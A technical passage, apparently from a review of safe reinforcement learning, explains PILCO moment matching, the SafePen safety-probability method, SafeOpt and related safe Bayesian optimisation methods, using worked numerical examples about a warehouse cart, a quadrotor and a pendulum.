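Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, explain that a single best-fitting model is inadequate because many functions fit a handful of transitions. A learner that picks one of them will soon make predictions outside the range of its data, where the chosen function is essentially arbitrary, and it can't tell when this happens. A Gaussian process averages over all the plausible functions, so its forecast gets wider where they disagree.

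The width of the forecast matters for safety because the mean can be physically impossible. Far from the data, the mean predicted changes fall back to zero, so a cart rolling at two metres per second is predicted to keep its speed but stay where it is. In the mean forecast the cart never reaches the walkway, so only the large variance makes the policy look risky.

### One step of moment matching

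The forecast for the first step is Gaussian if the learner knows the starting state exactly. After that it has only a distribution over states, and therefore over the commands that the policy will give. A Gaussian distribution that passes through a curved function generally stops being Gaussian, and the exact result has no usable formula. PILCO computes the mean and variance of this result, which is possible in closed form for the squared exponential kernel. It then continues with the Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. This is moment matching. If $\Delta_t$ is the predicted change of state, with mean $\mu_\Delta$ and covariance $\Sigma_\Delta$, the forecast moves on by

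$$\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + \mu_\Delta, \qquad \Sigma_{t+1} = \Sigma_t + \Sigma_\Delta + \mathrm{cov}[s_t,\Delta_t] + \mathrm{cov}[\Delta_t,s_t].$$

Uncertainty about the input can make a prediction less certain. In the model from the first section, which has two trials at commands 1 and 2, the predicted change in speed has a standard deviation of 0.10 if the command is exactly 2. Now suppose the command is uncertain, with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. The model's variance, averaged over the plausible commands, is 0.088, because many of them lie some way from the trials. The model's mean also varies with the command, which adds 0.022. The total variance is 0.110, so the standard deviation rises to 0.33.

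A method that needs less computation approximates the model's mean with a straight line around the expected command and uses the model's variance at that command. Here it would give a standard deviation of 0.11, a third of the moment-matched value. Deisenroth and colleagues warn that such linearisation can underestimate the uncertainty of a forecast.

Moment matching also gives PILCO its gradients. Write $z_t$ for the mean and covariance of the forecast at step $t$ taken together. Each $z_t$ is a differentiable function of the one before it and of $\theta$, so the chain rule carries the gradient forward from step to step:

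$$\nabla_\theta z_t = \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial z_{t-1}}\,\nabla_\theta z_{t-1} + \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial\theta}.$$

The gradient computed by moment matching has no sampling noise, unlike the policy gradient in the first section, which was an average over noisy episodes. However, it is the gradient of an approximate forecast. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous-State POMDPs* (2016) favors moment matching over simulating many random trajectories from the model because moment matching gives smoother gradients and fewer local optima where the search can get stuck.

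### From a forecast to a safety probability

SafePen takes PILCO's forecast and computes the probability that the state at step $t$ is safe,

$$q_t = \int_S \mathcal N(s;\,\mu_t,\Sigma_t)\,ds.$$

It then multiplies these probabilities to estimate the safety probability of the whole episode, $Q(\theta) \approx \prod_t q_t$.

Take a trip of three control steps, and measure the cart's position on a scale where the trip starts at 0 and the walkway begins at 1. A candidate policy might have this forecast:

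| Step | Mean position | Standard deviation | Chance of being short of the walkway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.9996 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.933 |

The product is about 0.93, which meets a requirement of $q_{\min} = 0.9$. If the last standard deviation were 0.25, the final entry would fall to 0.885 and the product to 0.88, so the learner would not run the policy. The expected trip is the same in both cases, and the second policy fails only because the model's prediction is less certain. A few more trips in similar conditions might be enough to make it pass.

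The safety estimate has a gradient too:

$$\frac{dQ}{d\theta} = \sum_t \frac{dq_t}{d\theta}\prod_{j\ne t} q_j.$$

In the example, nearly all of it comes from the last step. Moving the last mean from 0.7 back to 0.65 raises $Q$ to 0.96, while a similar change at the first step does nothing. The formula is less helpful for a very dangerous policy. If several of the $q_t$ are close to zero, every term in the sum has at least one of them as a factor, so the gradient almost vanishes when it is most needed to make the policy safer.

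SafePen maximises $J(\theta) + \xi Q(\theta)$, where $J$ is the expected return under the model (the paper writes the sum as $R + \xi Q$) and $\xi$ is the weight on safety. A policy with a high enough return can maximise this sum and still be unsafe, so after the search the algorithm computes $Q$ again and checks it against $q_{\min}$. If the policy fails the check, the algorithm raises $\xi$ and searches again without running the policy. Otherwise, it runs the policy for one episode and adds the new data to the model. If $Q$ was also above a higher limit, the algorithm lowers $\xi$ so that the next search puts more weight on performance. In Polymenakos's doctoral thesis, *Safe Model Based Policy Search* (2020), the algorithm multiplies $\xi$ by 1.5 to raise it and by 0.75 to lower it.

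Suppose a fast policy has an expected return of 8 and $Q = 0.80$, while a careful one has a return of 7.5 and $Q = 0.95$. With $\xi = 2$, the fast policy scores higher, 9.6 to 9.4, but the check rejects it before the cart moves. With $\xi = 3$, it still scores higher, 10.40 to 10.35, and the check rejects it again. With $\xi = 4.5$, the careful policy scores higher, 11.78 to 11.60, and runs.

The 2019 SafePen paper and its extended version use $\epsilon$ inconsistently. Polymenakos and colleagues state the requirement as $Q > \epsilon$, and a figure in the extended version uses $\epsilon = 0.9$, but the parameter tables in that version give $\epsilon$ as the maximum tolerable risk, with values of 0.10 and 0.05. With $\epsilon = 0.10$, the algorithm as printed would allow a policy with a predicted accident rate of 89%. The thesis corrects the condition to $Q > 1 - \epsilon$, where $1 - \epsilon$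 is $q_{\min}$ in the notation used here.

### When multiplying the steps is cautious

The exact probability that an episode is safe is the probability that the first state is safe, times the probability that the second is safe given that the first was, and so on. SafePen multiplies the probabilities without conditioning on earlier states being safe. This would be correct if safety at each step were independent of safety at earlier steps, which is rarely true of a moving machine.

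If each of ten steps has a 0.98 chance of being safe and the steps are fully correlated, so that a trip is either safe throughout or unsafe throughout, the true safety probability is 0.98. The product of the per-step probabilities is $0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$, so SafePen would reject a policy that meets $q_{\min} = 0.9$. The error grows with the number of steps. Over 50 steps, the length of an episode in SafePen's main test, the product is 0.36. Halving the control interval would double the number of steps and reduce the product to 0.13, even though the cart would make the same trip.

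The product can also be too high. Suppose the cart is certain to spend exactly one step in a forbidden strip, and that step is equally likely to be any of ten. Each step is then safe with probability 0.9, so the product is about 0.35, although the true probability of staying safe for all ten steps is zero.

Fortunately, an error like this can't do much harm to a policy that passes the check. The first section bounded the probability of an accident by the expected number of unsafe steps, which here is the sum of the per-step risks. Since $1 - q_t \le -\ln q_t$,

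$$Q \;\ge\; 1 - \sum_t (1 - q_t) \;\ge\; 1 + \ln \prod_t q_t.$$

If the individual $q_t$ are correct and their product is at least 0.9, the true value is at least 0.895. At this threshold, multiplying them therefore overstates safety by at most half a percentage point, though it may lead to rejecting many good policies. Any serious danger has to come from errors in the $q_t$.

### When the forecast is too narrow

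The $q_t$ can be wrong even if the Gaussian process is a good model of each single step. One reason is that PILCO, as Deisenroth and colleagues describe it, treats uncertainty about the model as noise that takes a fresh value at every step, so errors partly cancel over an episode. Actual modelling errors usually don't cancel, because a floor that is more slippery than the model predicts is probably more slippery for the whole trip. Suppose the predicted change in speed has an error with a standard deviation of 0.02 metres per second at each of 25 steps. The error in the final speed then has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second if the errors are independent, and 0.5 if the same error repeats at every step.

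SafePen thus ignores correlation between steps in both the product and the forecast. In the product, this usually makes the estimate of $Q$ too low. In the forecast, it makes the spread too small, which makes the estimate too high when the cart's mean path stays short of the walkway.

Approximating the forecast with a Gaussian can also make the risk estimate wrong. Suppose the cart's wheels lock if it arrives slightly too fast, so that it has a 95% chance of stopping at 0.5 and a 5% chance of sliding to 1.1, into the walkway. The Gaussian with the same mean and variance has mean 0.53 and standard deviation 0.13, which gives a risk of about 0.02% instead of the true 5%. The approximation can also overestimate the risk. If the cart is equally likely to stop anywhere between 0.4 and 0.95, it can't reach the walkway, but the matching Gaussian gives a 2% chance that it does.

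Polymenakos tests a case of this kind in the thesis. The state $s$ stays fixed if $|s| \ge 1$ and otherwise becomes $\pm s^4$, keeping its sign. Trajectories that start with $|s| < 1$ therefore converge to zero. With an initial variance of 0.6 around zero, about 20% of trajectories start outside this range and never move, but moment matching predicts that the variance shrinks almost to nothing after enough steps. A safety check based on this prediction would wrongly indicate that the state almost always ends up near zero.

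The thesis concludes that moment matching tends to underestimate uncertainty and can let unsafe controllers through, and it proposes replacing the moment-matched value in the final check with formal error bounds. A simpler improvement would be to simulate random trajectories from the model and count the safe ones, since the final check, unlike the search, does not need smooth gradients. *Pathwise Conditioning of Gaussian Processes* (2020) compares moment matching with a path-based approach to PILCO's objective. If each simulated trajectory follows one function drawn from the Gaussian process, a slippery floor stays slippery until the trajectory ends. The count would then need neither the product formula nor the Gaussian approximation. It would still depend on the Gaussian process being right about the cart, which Polymenakos assumes throughout without trying to bound the error.

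### SafePen in simulation

In the main test, two cars approach a junction. The learner controls the force on one car and has to get it across. It counts as a collision if both cars are within about ten metres of the crossing point at the same time. The researchers ran SafePen 48 times, with up to 15 episodes per run and an allowed risk of 10% per episode, and compared it with PILCO using a fixed penalty for entering the unsafe region.

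| Learner | Collisions | Episodes | Collision rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafePen | 30 | 526 | 5.7% | 8.89 |
| Fixed penalty, $\xi = 1$ | 614 | 720 | 85% | 5.06 |
| Fixed penalty, $\xi = 10$ | 32 | 720 | 4.4% | 9.87 |
| Fixed penalty, $\xi = 20$ | 81 | 720 | 11% | 9.96 |

SafePen and the penalty of 10 both stayed within the allowed risk, though the penalty of 10 had a slightly lower collision rate and a somewhat higher cost. The better argument for SafePen is that nobody knows the right penalty weight in advance. An engineer who started with a weight of 1 would have had a collision on most trips before finding out it was wrong. Choosing a very large weight would not have been safe either, because doubling it from 10 to 20 more than doubled the collisions.

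In one of the 48 runs, SafePen never drove because no policy it found passed the check, so it had no collisions but also learned nothing. A policy can fail the check because the model has too little data, and the model gets no more data as long as every policy fails. Polymenakos and colleagues describe this outcome as uncommon but possible. An engineer could resolve this by collecting more data with a policy she already trusts.

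The researchers also tried replacing $Q$ in the search with other measures of safety, while keeping $Q$ for the final check. They gave each version 32 runs:

| Safety term in the search | Collisions | Episodes | Collision rate | Runs without a solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability $Q$ | 12 | 327 | 3.7% | 0 |
| Exponential penalty | 8 | 412 | 1.9% | 0 |
| Logarithm of $Q$ | 4 | 166 | 2.4% | 4 |
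| Sum of the $q_t$ | 11 | 315 | 3.5% | 6 |

The logarithm turns the product into a sum and removes the vanishing gradient, but four runs that used it found no controller. The exponential penalty, a smooth cost for being near the unsafe region, had the lowest collision rate and solved every run, though its average cost was slightly higher than that of $Q$ (9.19 against 8.75). The researchers kept $Q$ as their default, partly for simplicity.

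A further comparison used the exponential penalty throughout and varied only how the learner set the penalty's weight, $\xi$. A fixed $\xi$ of 5 led to 36 collisions in 240 episodes, and a fixed $\xi$ of 10 led to none. A version that checked each policy and could only raise $\xi$ had no collisions in 138 episodes when it started from 5. SafePen, which can also lower $\xi$, had one collision in 97 episodes when it started from 5 and two in 138 when it started from 10. Its average cost was 14.51 when it started from 5, worse than the 13.31 of a fixed $\xi$ of 10, and 12.66 when it started from 10. Adapting the weight therefore made the result depend much less on the initial value, but did not clearly improve on a well-chosen fixed weight.

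The next task was heating two rooms that share one air supply. Room 1 had to warm up from 15°C to 20°C while room 2, already at 20°C, stayed below 20.5°C. Plain PILCO broke this limit in an average of 4.5 out of five simulated half-days. SafePen never broke it in ten runs of five half-days each, and its temperature error was almost the same as plain PILCO's (0.95 against 0.94). A hand-tuned penalty also kept room 2 below the limit, but its error was 1.24. The task gave SafePen its best result, although 50 episodes without a violation are still compatible with a true violation rate of almost 6%, which is above the allowed 5%.

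The heating experiment was also an easy test of the forecast, because the simulator and the controller were both linear, and a linear system keeps a Gaussian distribution Gaussian. The cars at the junction had linear dynamics too, though their controller was nonlinear. Neither simulator includes abrupt changes in dynamics, such as wheels suddenly locking.

Swimmer, a harder task, simulates a two-joint robot that propels itself through a viscous fluid and has an eight-dimensional state. Without constraints, the robot often learns to slam its first joint to the limit, which gains speed early on but leaves it stuck in that position. The researchers limited the joint angles and allowed a 10% risk. SafePen averaged one violating episode out of a possible ten, which matches the allowed rate, but it could run fewer than ten episodes, so its rate per episode may have been higher. Its best return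 was 7.63, compared with 10.63 for a fixed penalty of 1, which had 7.4 violating episodes out of ten, and 4.80 for a fixed penalty of 10, which had 0.3.

Every policy that ran on Swimmer had a predicted safety of at least 0.9. If the predictions were accurate and many of them were well above 0.9, violations should have been rarer than one in ten. The result therefore shows no sign of a safety margin, but ten runs are too few to tell whether the forecasts were too optimistic.

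The counts for Swimmer also leave out the episodes before the first forecast. Like PILCO, SafePen first collects data without any check, using one episode at the junction, six in the heating task and ten for Swimmer. On a real cart, those first trips with random commands could be the most dangerous. All the tests took place in simulators, and Polymenakos and colleagues call physical systems an important challenge for later work.

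### The SafePILCO software

Polymenakos later released the method as SafePILCO, an open-source Python package, and tested its PILCO component on five standard simulated tasks, including a mountain car, several pendulums and Swimmer. The thesis describes three limits on where the software applies. The learner has to observe the full state at every step. The safe or the unsafe region has to be a box aligned with the state variables, because the integral for $q_t$ is hard to compute for other shapes. Several boxes together can cover an irregular obstacle. The dynamics also have to be smooth, which rules out most tasks where objects can make contact, such as a cart that might hit a kerb.

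A single Gaussian also works poorly when the starting states vary widely. In the pendulum swing-up task, Polymenakos had to restrict the starting position to near the bottom because forecasts from arbitrary angles were useless for planning.

With little data, the fitted length-scales and noise level can take extreme values. Polymenakos recommends that users fix the noise level, put priors on the other settings, or collect more data before the first search. He recommends this for numerical stability, but it also matters for safety, because the same settings determine the width of the forecast and therefore which policies pass the check. SafeOpt also depends on such settings, although it models a policy's outcome directly as a function of its gains and doesn't forecast a trajectory.

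### Learning the safety gradient without a model

A learner can also follow the gradient of $Q$ with no model at all. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, derive it with $G$ in place of the return in the ordinary policy gradient, where $G$ is 1 if every state in the episode is safe and 0 otherwise. For an episode that starts in a safe state,

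$$\nabla Q(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,G\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

This estimate needs no Gaussian assumption or product formula and is correct on average whatever the dynamics, but it is very noisy. Every unsafe episode contributes zero, so if a policy is safe on 1% of its trips, the other 99% provide no information about safety. Subtracting a baseline such as 0.9 from $G$ would make unsafe episodes contribute too.

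In a simulated navigation task with five obstacles, the agent learned a safe route after 40,000 episodes with one fixed weight on safety. With the worst of the weights the researchers tried, it took two million. SafePen's limit of 15 episodes is orders of magnitude lower, but its junction task is a different problem, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the noise by replacing $G$ at each step with a learned estimate of the probability of staying safe from then on, provided that the episode has been safe so far. An episode that ends in a crash therefore still contributes information from the steps before the crash. They prove that the new weights vary less than the old ones, though the proof leaves out the $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ terms that the weights multiply.

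Their algorithm also adapts the weight on safety, here called $\lambda$, after every episode:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\lambda - \eta_\lambda\,(G - q_{\min})\big).$$

With $q_{\min} = 0.95$ and a step size of 0.002, a safe episode lowers $\lambda$ by 0.0001 and an unsafe one raises it by 0.0019, so the changes balance when one episode in twenty is unsafe. This algorithm raises $\lambda$ after an unsafe episode, whereas SafePen raises its weight in response to a bad forecast.

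The guarantee therefore covers only average safety. If the learner fully solves the policy search between changes of $\lambda$ (the experiments took a single gradient step), the safety probability averaged over all its policies is at least $q_{\min}$ in the long run. Some of those policies can be far less safe. In the navigation test, average safety settled near the target of 95% over 250,000 episodes, which means roughly 12,500 collisions. That many collisions would be harmless in a simulator but unacceptable in a real warehouse.

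Constraining $Q$ directly made the trained policies safer. On Lunar Lander, where a simulated spacecraft had to keep its speed below 0.9 throughout the descent, this method kept 95.3% of test episodes safe, against a target of 95%. The original gradient without the learned estimate reached 93.3%, a learner that limited the expected cost reached 89.0%, and one with no constraint reached 84.3%.

On CarGoal1, a navigation task from the Safety Gym benchmark, the gap looks just as large, with 99.1% safety against 89.4% for the limit on expected cost, but a single failed run may account for all of it. The standard deviation of the 89.4% figure is 29.8, and nine runs at about 99% and one at zero would produce that mean and standard deviation. On PointGoal1 the gap was smaller, 94.3% against 89.4%, and results also varied widely between runs.

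## Modelling the outcome of a policy instead of the dynamics

SafePen forecasts an episode one step at a time, so errors in the forecast can build up. A learner can skip the forecast and model only the final result. It drives the cart with one setting of the gains, scores the trip, and fits a Gaussian process that predicts the score from the gains. The score comes from the real cart, so it already reflects wheel slip, delays and anything else a dynamics model might miss.

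This is a form of Bayesian optimisation, which uses a probabilistic model to choose the next experiment. It requires very little knowledge of the machine. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, point out that the user doesn't even have to know the control law, as long as she can set some of its parameters and measure the result. But ordinary Bayesian optimisation is dangerous on hardware, because the most informative settings are often far from any that have worked. SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, runs only settings that it can certify as safe from the trials so far.

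### The SafeOpt algorithm

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, start with a finite list of candidate policies. An unknown function $f(\theta)$ gives the score of each one, and every policy that the learner runs must have $f(\theta) \ge h$, where $h$ is now a minimum score and not a cost limit. The engineer supplies at least one policy that she knows to be safe. She also supplies a Lipschitz constant $L$, which means that the scores of two policies never differ by more than $L$ times the distance between their parameters. Each round then has five steps:

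1. Fit the Gaussian process to all the scores so far and compute a confidence interval for every candidate, $\mu(\theta) \pm \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(\theta)$. Keep only the part that overlaps with the candidate's earlier intervals, and call its ends $l(\theta)$ and $u(\theta)$.
2. Certify a candidate $\theta'$ as safe if some policy $\theta$ that was already certified satisfies $l(\theta) - L\|\theta - \theta'\| \ge h$.
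3. List the certified policies that might be the best, which are those whose $u(\theta)$ is at least as high as the highest $l$ in the certified set.
4. List the certified policies that might enlarge the set. A policy $\theta$ belongs here if $u(\theta) - L\|\theta-\theta'\| \ge h$ for at least one uncertified $\theta'$.
5. Run the policy with the widest interval on either list and record its score.

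The search can stop when every interval on the two lists is narrower than a chosen tolerance. The learner then returns the certified policy with the highest $l$.

Step 4 makes the learner run some policies that it will not end up using. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always runs the certified policy with the highest $u$. Over 100 random test functions, the simpler rule ended further from the best reachable score on average. It sometimes skipped mediocre policies at the edge of the certified set, even though better ones lay just beyond.

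### One expansion step with numbers

The cart's first gain stays at 1, and the learner chooses the braking gain from 1.5, 1.6, ..., 2.5. The score is higher for quicker trips and falls sharply if the cart gets too close to the walkway. Any score below $h = 0$ is unacceptable. The engineer knows that a braking gain of 2 is safe, and she assumes $L = 4$. The Gaussian process has $\sigma_f = 1$, a length-scale of 0.5 and a noise variance of 0.01, and the intervals extend two standard deviations on each side.

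The first trial, at 2.0, scores 0.8, with an interval from 0.59 to 0.99. A neighbour 0.1 away can score at most 0.4 less, so its score is at least 0.19 and the learner certifies both 1.9 and 2.1. At a distance of 0.2 the guaranteed minimum is $0.59 - 0.8 = -0.21$, so the learner still cannot try 1.8 or 2.2.

Any of the three certified gains might be the best, and a good result at any of them might enlarge the set. The intervals at 1.9 and 2.1 are equally wide and more than twice as wide as the one at 2.0. The learner tries 1.9, which scores 1.0.

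| Braking gain | Interval after first trial | Interval after second trial | Certified after second trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | −0.81 to 1.96 | 0.21 to 1.94 | no |
| 1.7 | −0.45 to 1.77 | 0.48 to 1.70 | no |
| 1.8 | −0.06 to 1.52 | 0.68 to 1.43 | yes |
| 1.9 | 0.33 to 1.22 | 0.78 to 1.14 | yes |
| 2.0 | 0.59 to 0.99 | 0.65 to 0.99 | yes |
| 2.1 | 0.33 to 1.22 | 0.33 to 1.04 | yes |

The lower bound at 1.9 has risen to 0.78, which is high enough to certify 1.8 but just too low to certify 1.7. The gain of 1.8 has the widest interval, so the learner tries it next.

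The lower bounds at 1.6 and 1.7 are also above zero, so the learner could certify both now if it used the Gaussian process alone, without the Lipschitz constant. This option, which Sui and colleagues mention, expands the safe set faster, but the engineer then relies entirely on the kernel being correct for gains nobody has tried.

### What the theorem guarantees

The safety argument is short. If every confidence interval contains the true score, then a newly certified policy satisfies

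$$f(\theta') \;\ge\; f(\theta) - L\|\theta-\theta'\| \;\ge\; l(\theta) - L\|\theta-\theta'\| \;\ge\; h.$$

Sui and colleagues use a multiplier $\beta$ for which all the intervals contain the true scores at once with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that $f$ is smooth enough under the chosen kernel and the noise is bounded. With that probability, no trial has a true score below $h$.

The theorem also shows that, after enough trials, SafeOpt's chosen policy scores within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy in the reachable set. This is the set a learner could certify if it could measure $f$ only to within $\varepsilon$. The learner starts from the known safe policies, adds every $\theta'$ with $f(\theta) - \varepsilon - L\|\theta-\theta'\| \ge h$ for some $\theta$ already in the set, and repeats until nothing new qualifies. In the proof, the intervals on the two lists keep shrinking while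 the certified set stays the same. Once they are all narrower than $\varepsilon$, either the set grows or the learner has already certified everything reachable. This process must end because the list of candidates is finite.

The bound on how many trials are enough grows with the size of the reachable set and with $1/\varepsilon^2$. For a thousand reachable policies, a noise variance of 0.01 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it is well over 170,000 trials. The theorem is therefore useful mainly for its safety guarantee, which applies from the first trial.

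That half concerns the true score, which is an average if trips vary. A policy can therefore meet the requirement and still end some trips in the walkway, as it can under a limit on expected cost. To limit that risk, the engineer has to raise $h$ or score each policy on its worst trips.

### Tuning a quadrotor

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, were the first to use SafeOpt on a real robot. They dropped the Lipschitz constant, which they considered an extra parameter to tune, and certified a policy whenever the Gaussian process's lower bound was above the threshold. To check whether a trial might enlarge the certified set, their version adds an imaginary trial that scores $u(\theta)$, recomputes the lower bounds and counts the newly certified policies.

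The robot was a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0 that had to move one metre sideways. The researchers tuned two gains, one on the position error and one on the speed, and scored each setting over five seconds. They searched a grid of 10,000 combinations, with gains between $-0.6$ and $0.1$, including some that would certainly crash the drone. The search started from $(-0.4, -0.4)$, which was stable but performed poorly. The first few trials stayed close to this point, later ones spread out to enlarge the certified set, and the last ones clustered around the best gains.

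After 30 trials, or two and a half minutes of scored flight, the drone responded quickly and smoothly, and no trial had scored below the threshold. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have begun at $(0.1, 0.1)$, where the controller is unstable. Thirty trials without a violation are good evidence that the method can work on hardware, but they can't rule out a violation rate of several percent. The intervals extended two standard deviations on each side, which is narrower than the theorem requires.

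Berkenkamp and colleagues used a minimum performance as the safety threshold because unstable controllers perform very badly. They meant to set it slightly below the starting controller's score, since otherwise the learner can't certify any similar controllers as safe. (The printed formula puts the starting controller 5% below the threshold, which must be a mistake.) A single score suits the drone, but a cart can be fast and dangerous at the same time. Later versions therefore fit a separate Gaussian process to each safety constraint and certify a policy only if it meets all of them.

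### Why the search can miss a separate safe region

SafeOpt only certifies policies near those it has already certified. If a band of unsafe gains separates two safe regions, the learner can't cross it, because it never runs a policy inside the band. A band of safe but mediocre gains can also stop it. In the cart example, a gain needs a lower bound of at least 0.4 to certify a neighbour 0.1 away, so a band of gains that score 0.3 would block the search.

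The outcome therefore depends heavily on the starting policy. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which applies safe search to mobile networks, warns that a badly chosen starting set and cautious settings can confine the search to a small region. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) improves on SafeOpt's convergence but has the same restriction. The starting policy can come from a simulator or careful experiments, and it doesn't have to perform well. For a mobile robot, a policy that barely moves may be enough.

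Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, found a way across the gap. SafeOpt treats a trial as something that nobody can interrupt. On a real robot, the learner can watch the state and switch to a safe policy before anything goes wrong. GoSafe works in three stages:

1. Run SafeOpt from the usual starting state.
2. Run certified policies from other starting states as well, to learn from which states they can recover.
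3. Try gains from anywhere in the parameter space. If the state approaches the edge of the region from which a known policy can recover, switch to that policy and mark the trial as stopped. If the trial finishes, add its gains to the certified set and explore around them with SafeOpt.

The cart could try a weak braking gain this way, switching to approved gains while it still had room to stop.

Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that balances on the end of a rotating arm, and tuned two of its gains. They gave the first stage 20 trials and the second 100. The third stage stopped most of its trials early but eventually found a second safe region, where the best controller scored slightly higher than the best in the first region. They ran the whole procedure several times, and the pole never fell. In two runs, a standard method that only discourages violations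 found a similar controller in 28 and 18 trials, with 10 and 7 failures respectively. GoSafe avoided those failures but needed 120 trials before it began looking for the second region.

GoSafe's second stage covers the state space with a grid, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) instead gets its backup policies from safe trips it has already made. If the cart passes through a state on a safe trip, the gains used on that trip can bring it safely through the rest of the trip from that state, however it got there. A trip with 100 state measurements therefore provides 100 states with a known backup.

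This reasoning assumes that the same state and gains always lead to the same trajectory, so a backup learned on a dry floor may fail on a wet one. The method also requires a bound on how far the state can move between two measurements. Finally, the constraint must apply to the worst moment of a trip, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle. With a limit on total cost, the parts before and after the switch could each stay within the limit but together exceed it.

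Sukhija and colleagues ran GoSafeOpt on a seven-joint robot arm, where separate safe regions occur, and it performed considerably better than SafeOpt. They also prove that it finds the best safe policy overall, under conditions they expect to hold in many practical cases. GoSafeOpt can handle more state variables than GoSafe, but it doesn't raise the number of policy parameters the learner can tune.

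### One data point per trial

SafeOpt doesn't need a dynamics model, moment matching or a product of per-step probabilities, but it learns much less from each trial. A 50-step trip gives SafePen 50 examples of how the cart moves, while SafeOpt gets one score. A dynamics model also remains useful when the task changes, whereas a model of scores must be learned again.

Conditions that vary between trips make this worse, because gains that are safe with a light load may be dangerous with a heavy one. If the learner can observe the conditions beforehand, it can add them as inputs to the Gaussian process and certify policies only for the current conditions, as Stenger and colleagues describe. For the cart, the load would become another input dimension alongside the gains.

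The search space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 100 values per gain, two gains give 10,000 combinations, as in the quadrotor study, and six give $10^{12}$. A learner can check a random sample of these instead of the full grid, but it also needs trials close enough to the sampled combinations to be informative. The quadrotor's gains each covered a range of 14 length-scales, so dividing the space into cells one length-scale wide gives 196 cells for two gains and about 7.5 million for six with the same range.

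In practice, the method has been used mainly to tune small controllers. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies that tuned controllers on real hardware with Bayesian optimisation, and the vast majority tuned fewer than ten parameters. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) reports that controller tuning in general typically involves a few to several tens of parameters. This is enough for a PID controller or the cart's two gains, but far too few for a neural network with a million weights.

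### Extending the search to more parameters

*Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) assumes more structure by building the model from a sum of simpler functions, each of which depends on fewer parameters. If each of six gains had a separate effect on the score, the learner would have to cover only $6 \times 14 = 84$ cells instead of 7.5 million. SafeOpt searches for policies that might enlarge the safe set by comparing every certified candidate with every uncertified one. The additive method replaces this search with a faster approximation based on the set's boundary.

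*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) accepts weaker safety in order to handle hundreds of parameters. It identifies safe policies by the upper end of the confidence interval, $\mu + \beta\sigma$, which lets the search jump between separate regions. For a policy to be safe with probability $\alpha$, the paper requires $\Phi(\beta) \le 1-\alpha$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. At $\alpha = 0.9$, this means $\beta \le -1.28$, so the "upper" bound lies below the mean. If $\beta$ is above zero, the guaranteed probability of safety per trial is below 50%. The method therefore cannot be both optimistic and safe in SafeOpt's sense.

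*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a policy network that takes a target reward and a target cost as inputs. The learner keeps the network's weights fixed and runs a SafeOpt-style search over the two targets. The search is two-dimensional regardless of the network's size, but it can find only behaviour that the network already produces for some pair of targets.

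Other recent work keeps all the parameters and searches locally. In *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025) trace many failures in high dimensions to the way users initialise the Gaussian process, which can make the gradients used to fit it almost vanish. They find that methods that encourage local search work better in high dimensions, and that setting the length-scales by maximum likelihood is enough for state-of-the-art results. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) searches locally for safe policies, within small cubes of the parameter space. It also estimates from the data how much the score function can vary, which SafeOpt requires the user to know beforehand.

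A local search can also follow the gradient of the Gaussian process, because a Gaussian process model of the score also gives a mean and a variance for its slope. In the cart example, the slope at a braking gain of 1.9 has a mean of $-1.14$ and a standard deviation of 1.18 after two trials, so the chance that slightly weaker braking would improve the score is about 83%. With a hundred gains, the learner would need to estimate a hundred slopes at one point, which is far easier than modelling the score over the whole space.

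*GRAPE* (2026) does this in two stages. It first chooses trials that reduce the uncertainty about the gradient, then moves in the direction with the largest expected improvement, given that the move is an improvement. This direction provably converges to the steepest one as the gradient estimate becomes more certain, but GRAPE has no safety constraint.

*Local Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning with Crash Constraints* (2024) comes closer to what tuning a physical machine requires, and its method was used to tune PID controllers on real hardware. A failed trial returns no score, so the learner assigns it a pessimistic value to steer later steps away from that region. This helps the learner avoid repeating a crash but doesn't prevent the first one.

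*Optimal Parameter Adaptation for Safety-Critical Control via Safe Barrier Bayesian Optimization* (2025) combines gradients with a safety check before each trial. It estimates each constraint pessimistically with Gaussian processes and adds a barrier term to the search objective to discourage candidates near the edge of the estimated safe set. The learner follows the gradient of this objective inside the model and runs only the resulting policy on the machine. With $q$ constraints, that policy is safe with probability at least $(1-\delta)^q$, which is only 77% for five constraints at 95% each. A smaller $\delta$ raises this bound but makes the search more cautious. The engineer also has to supply a safe initial policy.

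## Correcting each action with a projection or a fallback controller

SafePen, SafeOpt and the gradient projections all assess whether a whole policy is acceptable, which gets harder as the number of parameters grows. But even a policy with a million weights gives the warehouse cart only one acceleration at a time. A safety filter checks each proposed action and, if necessary, replaces it with a safe one before the machine executes it. Because the filter comes last, it also covers the random noise that a learner adds to its commands to explore, which the approved box of gains did not.

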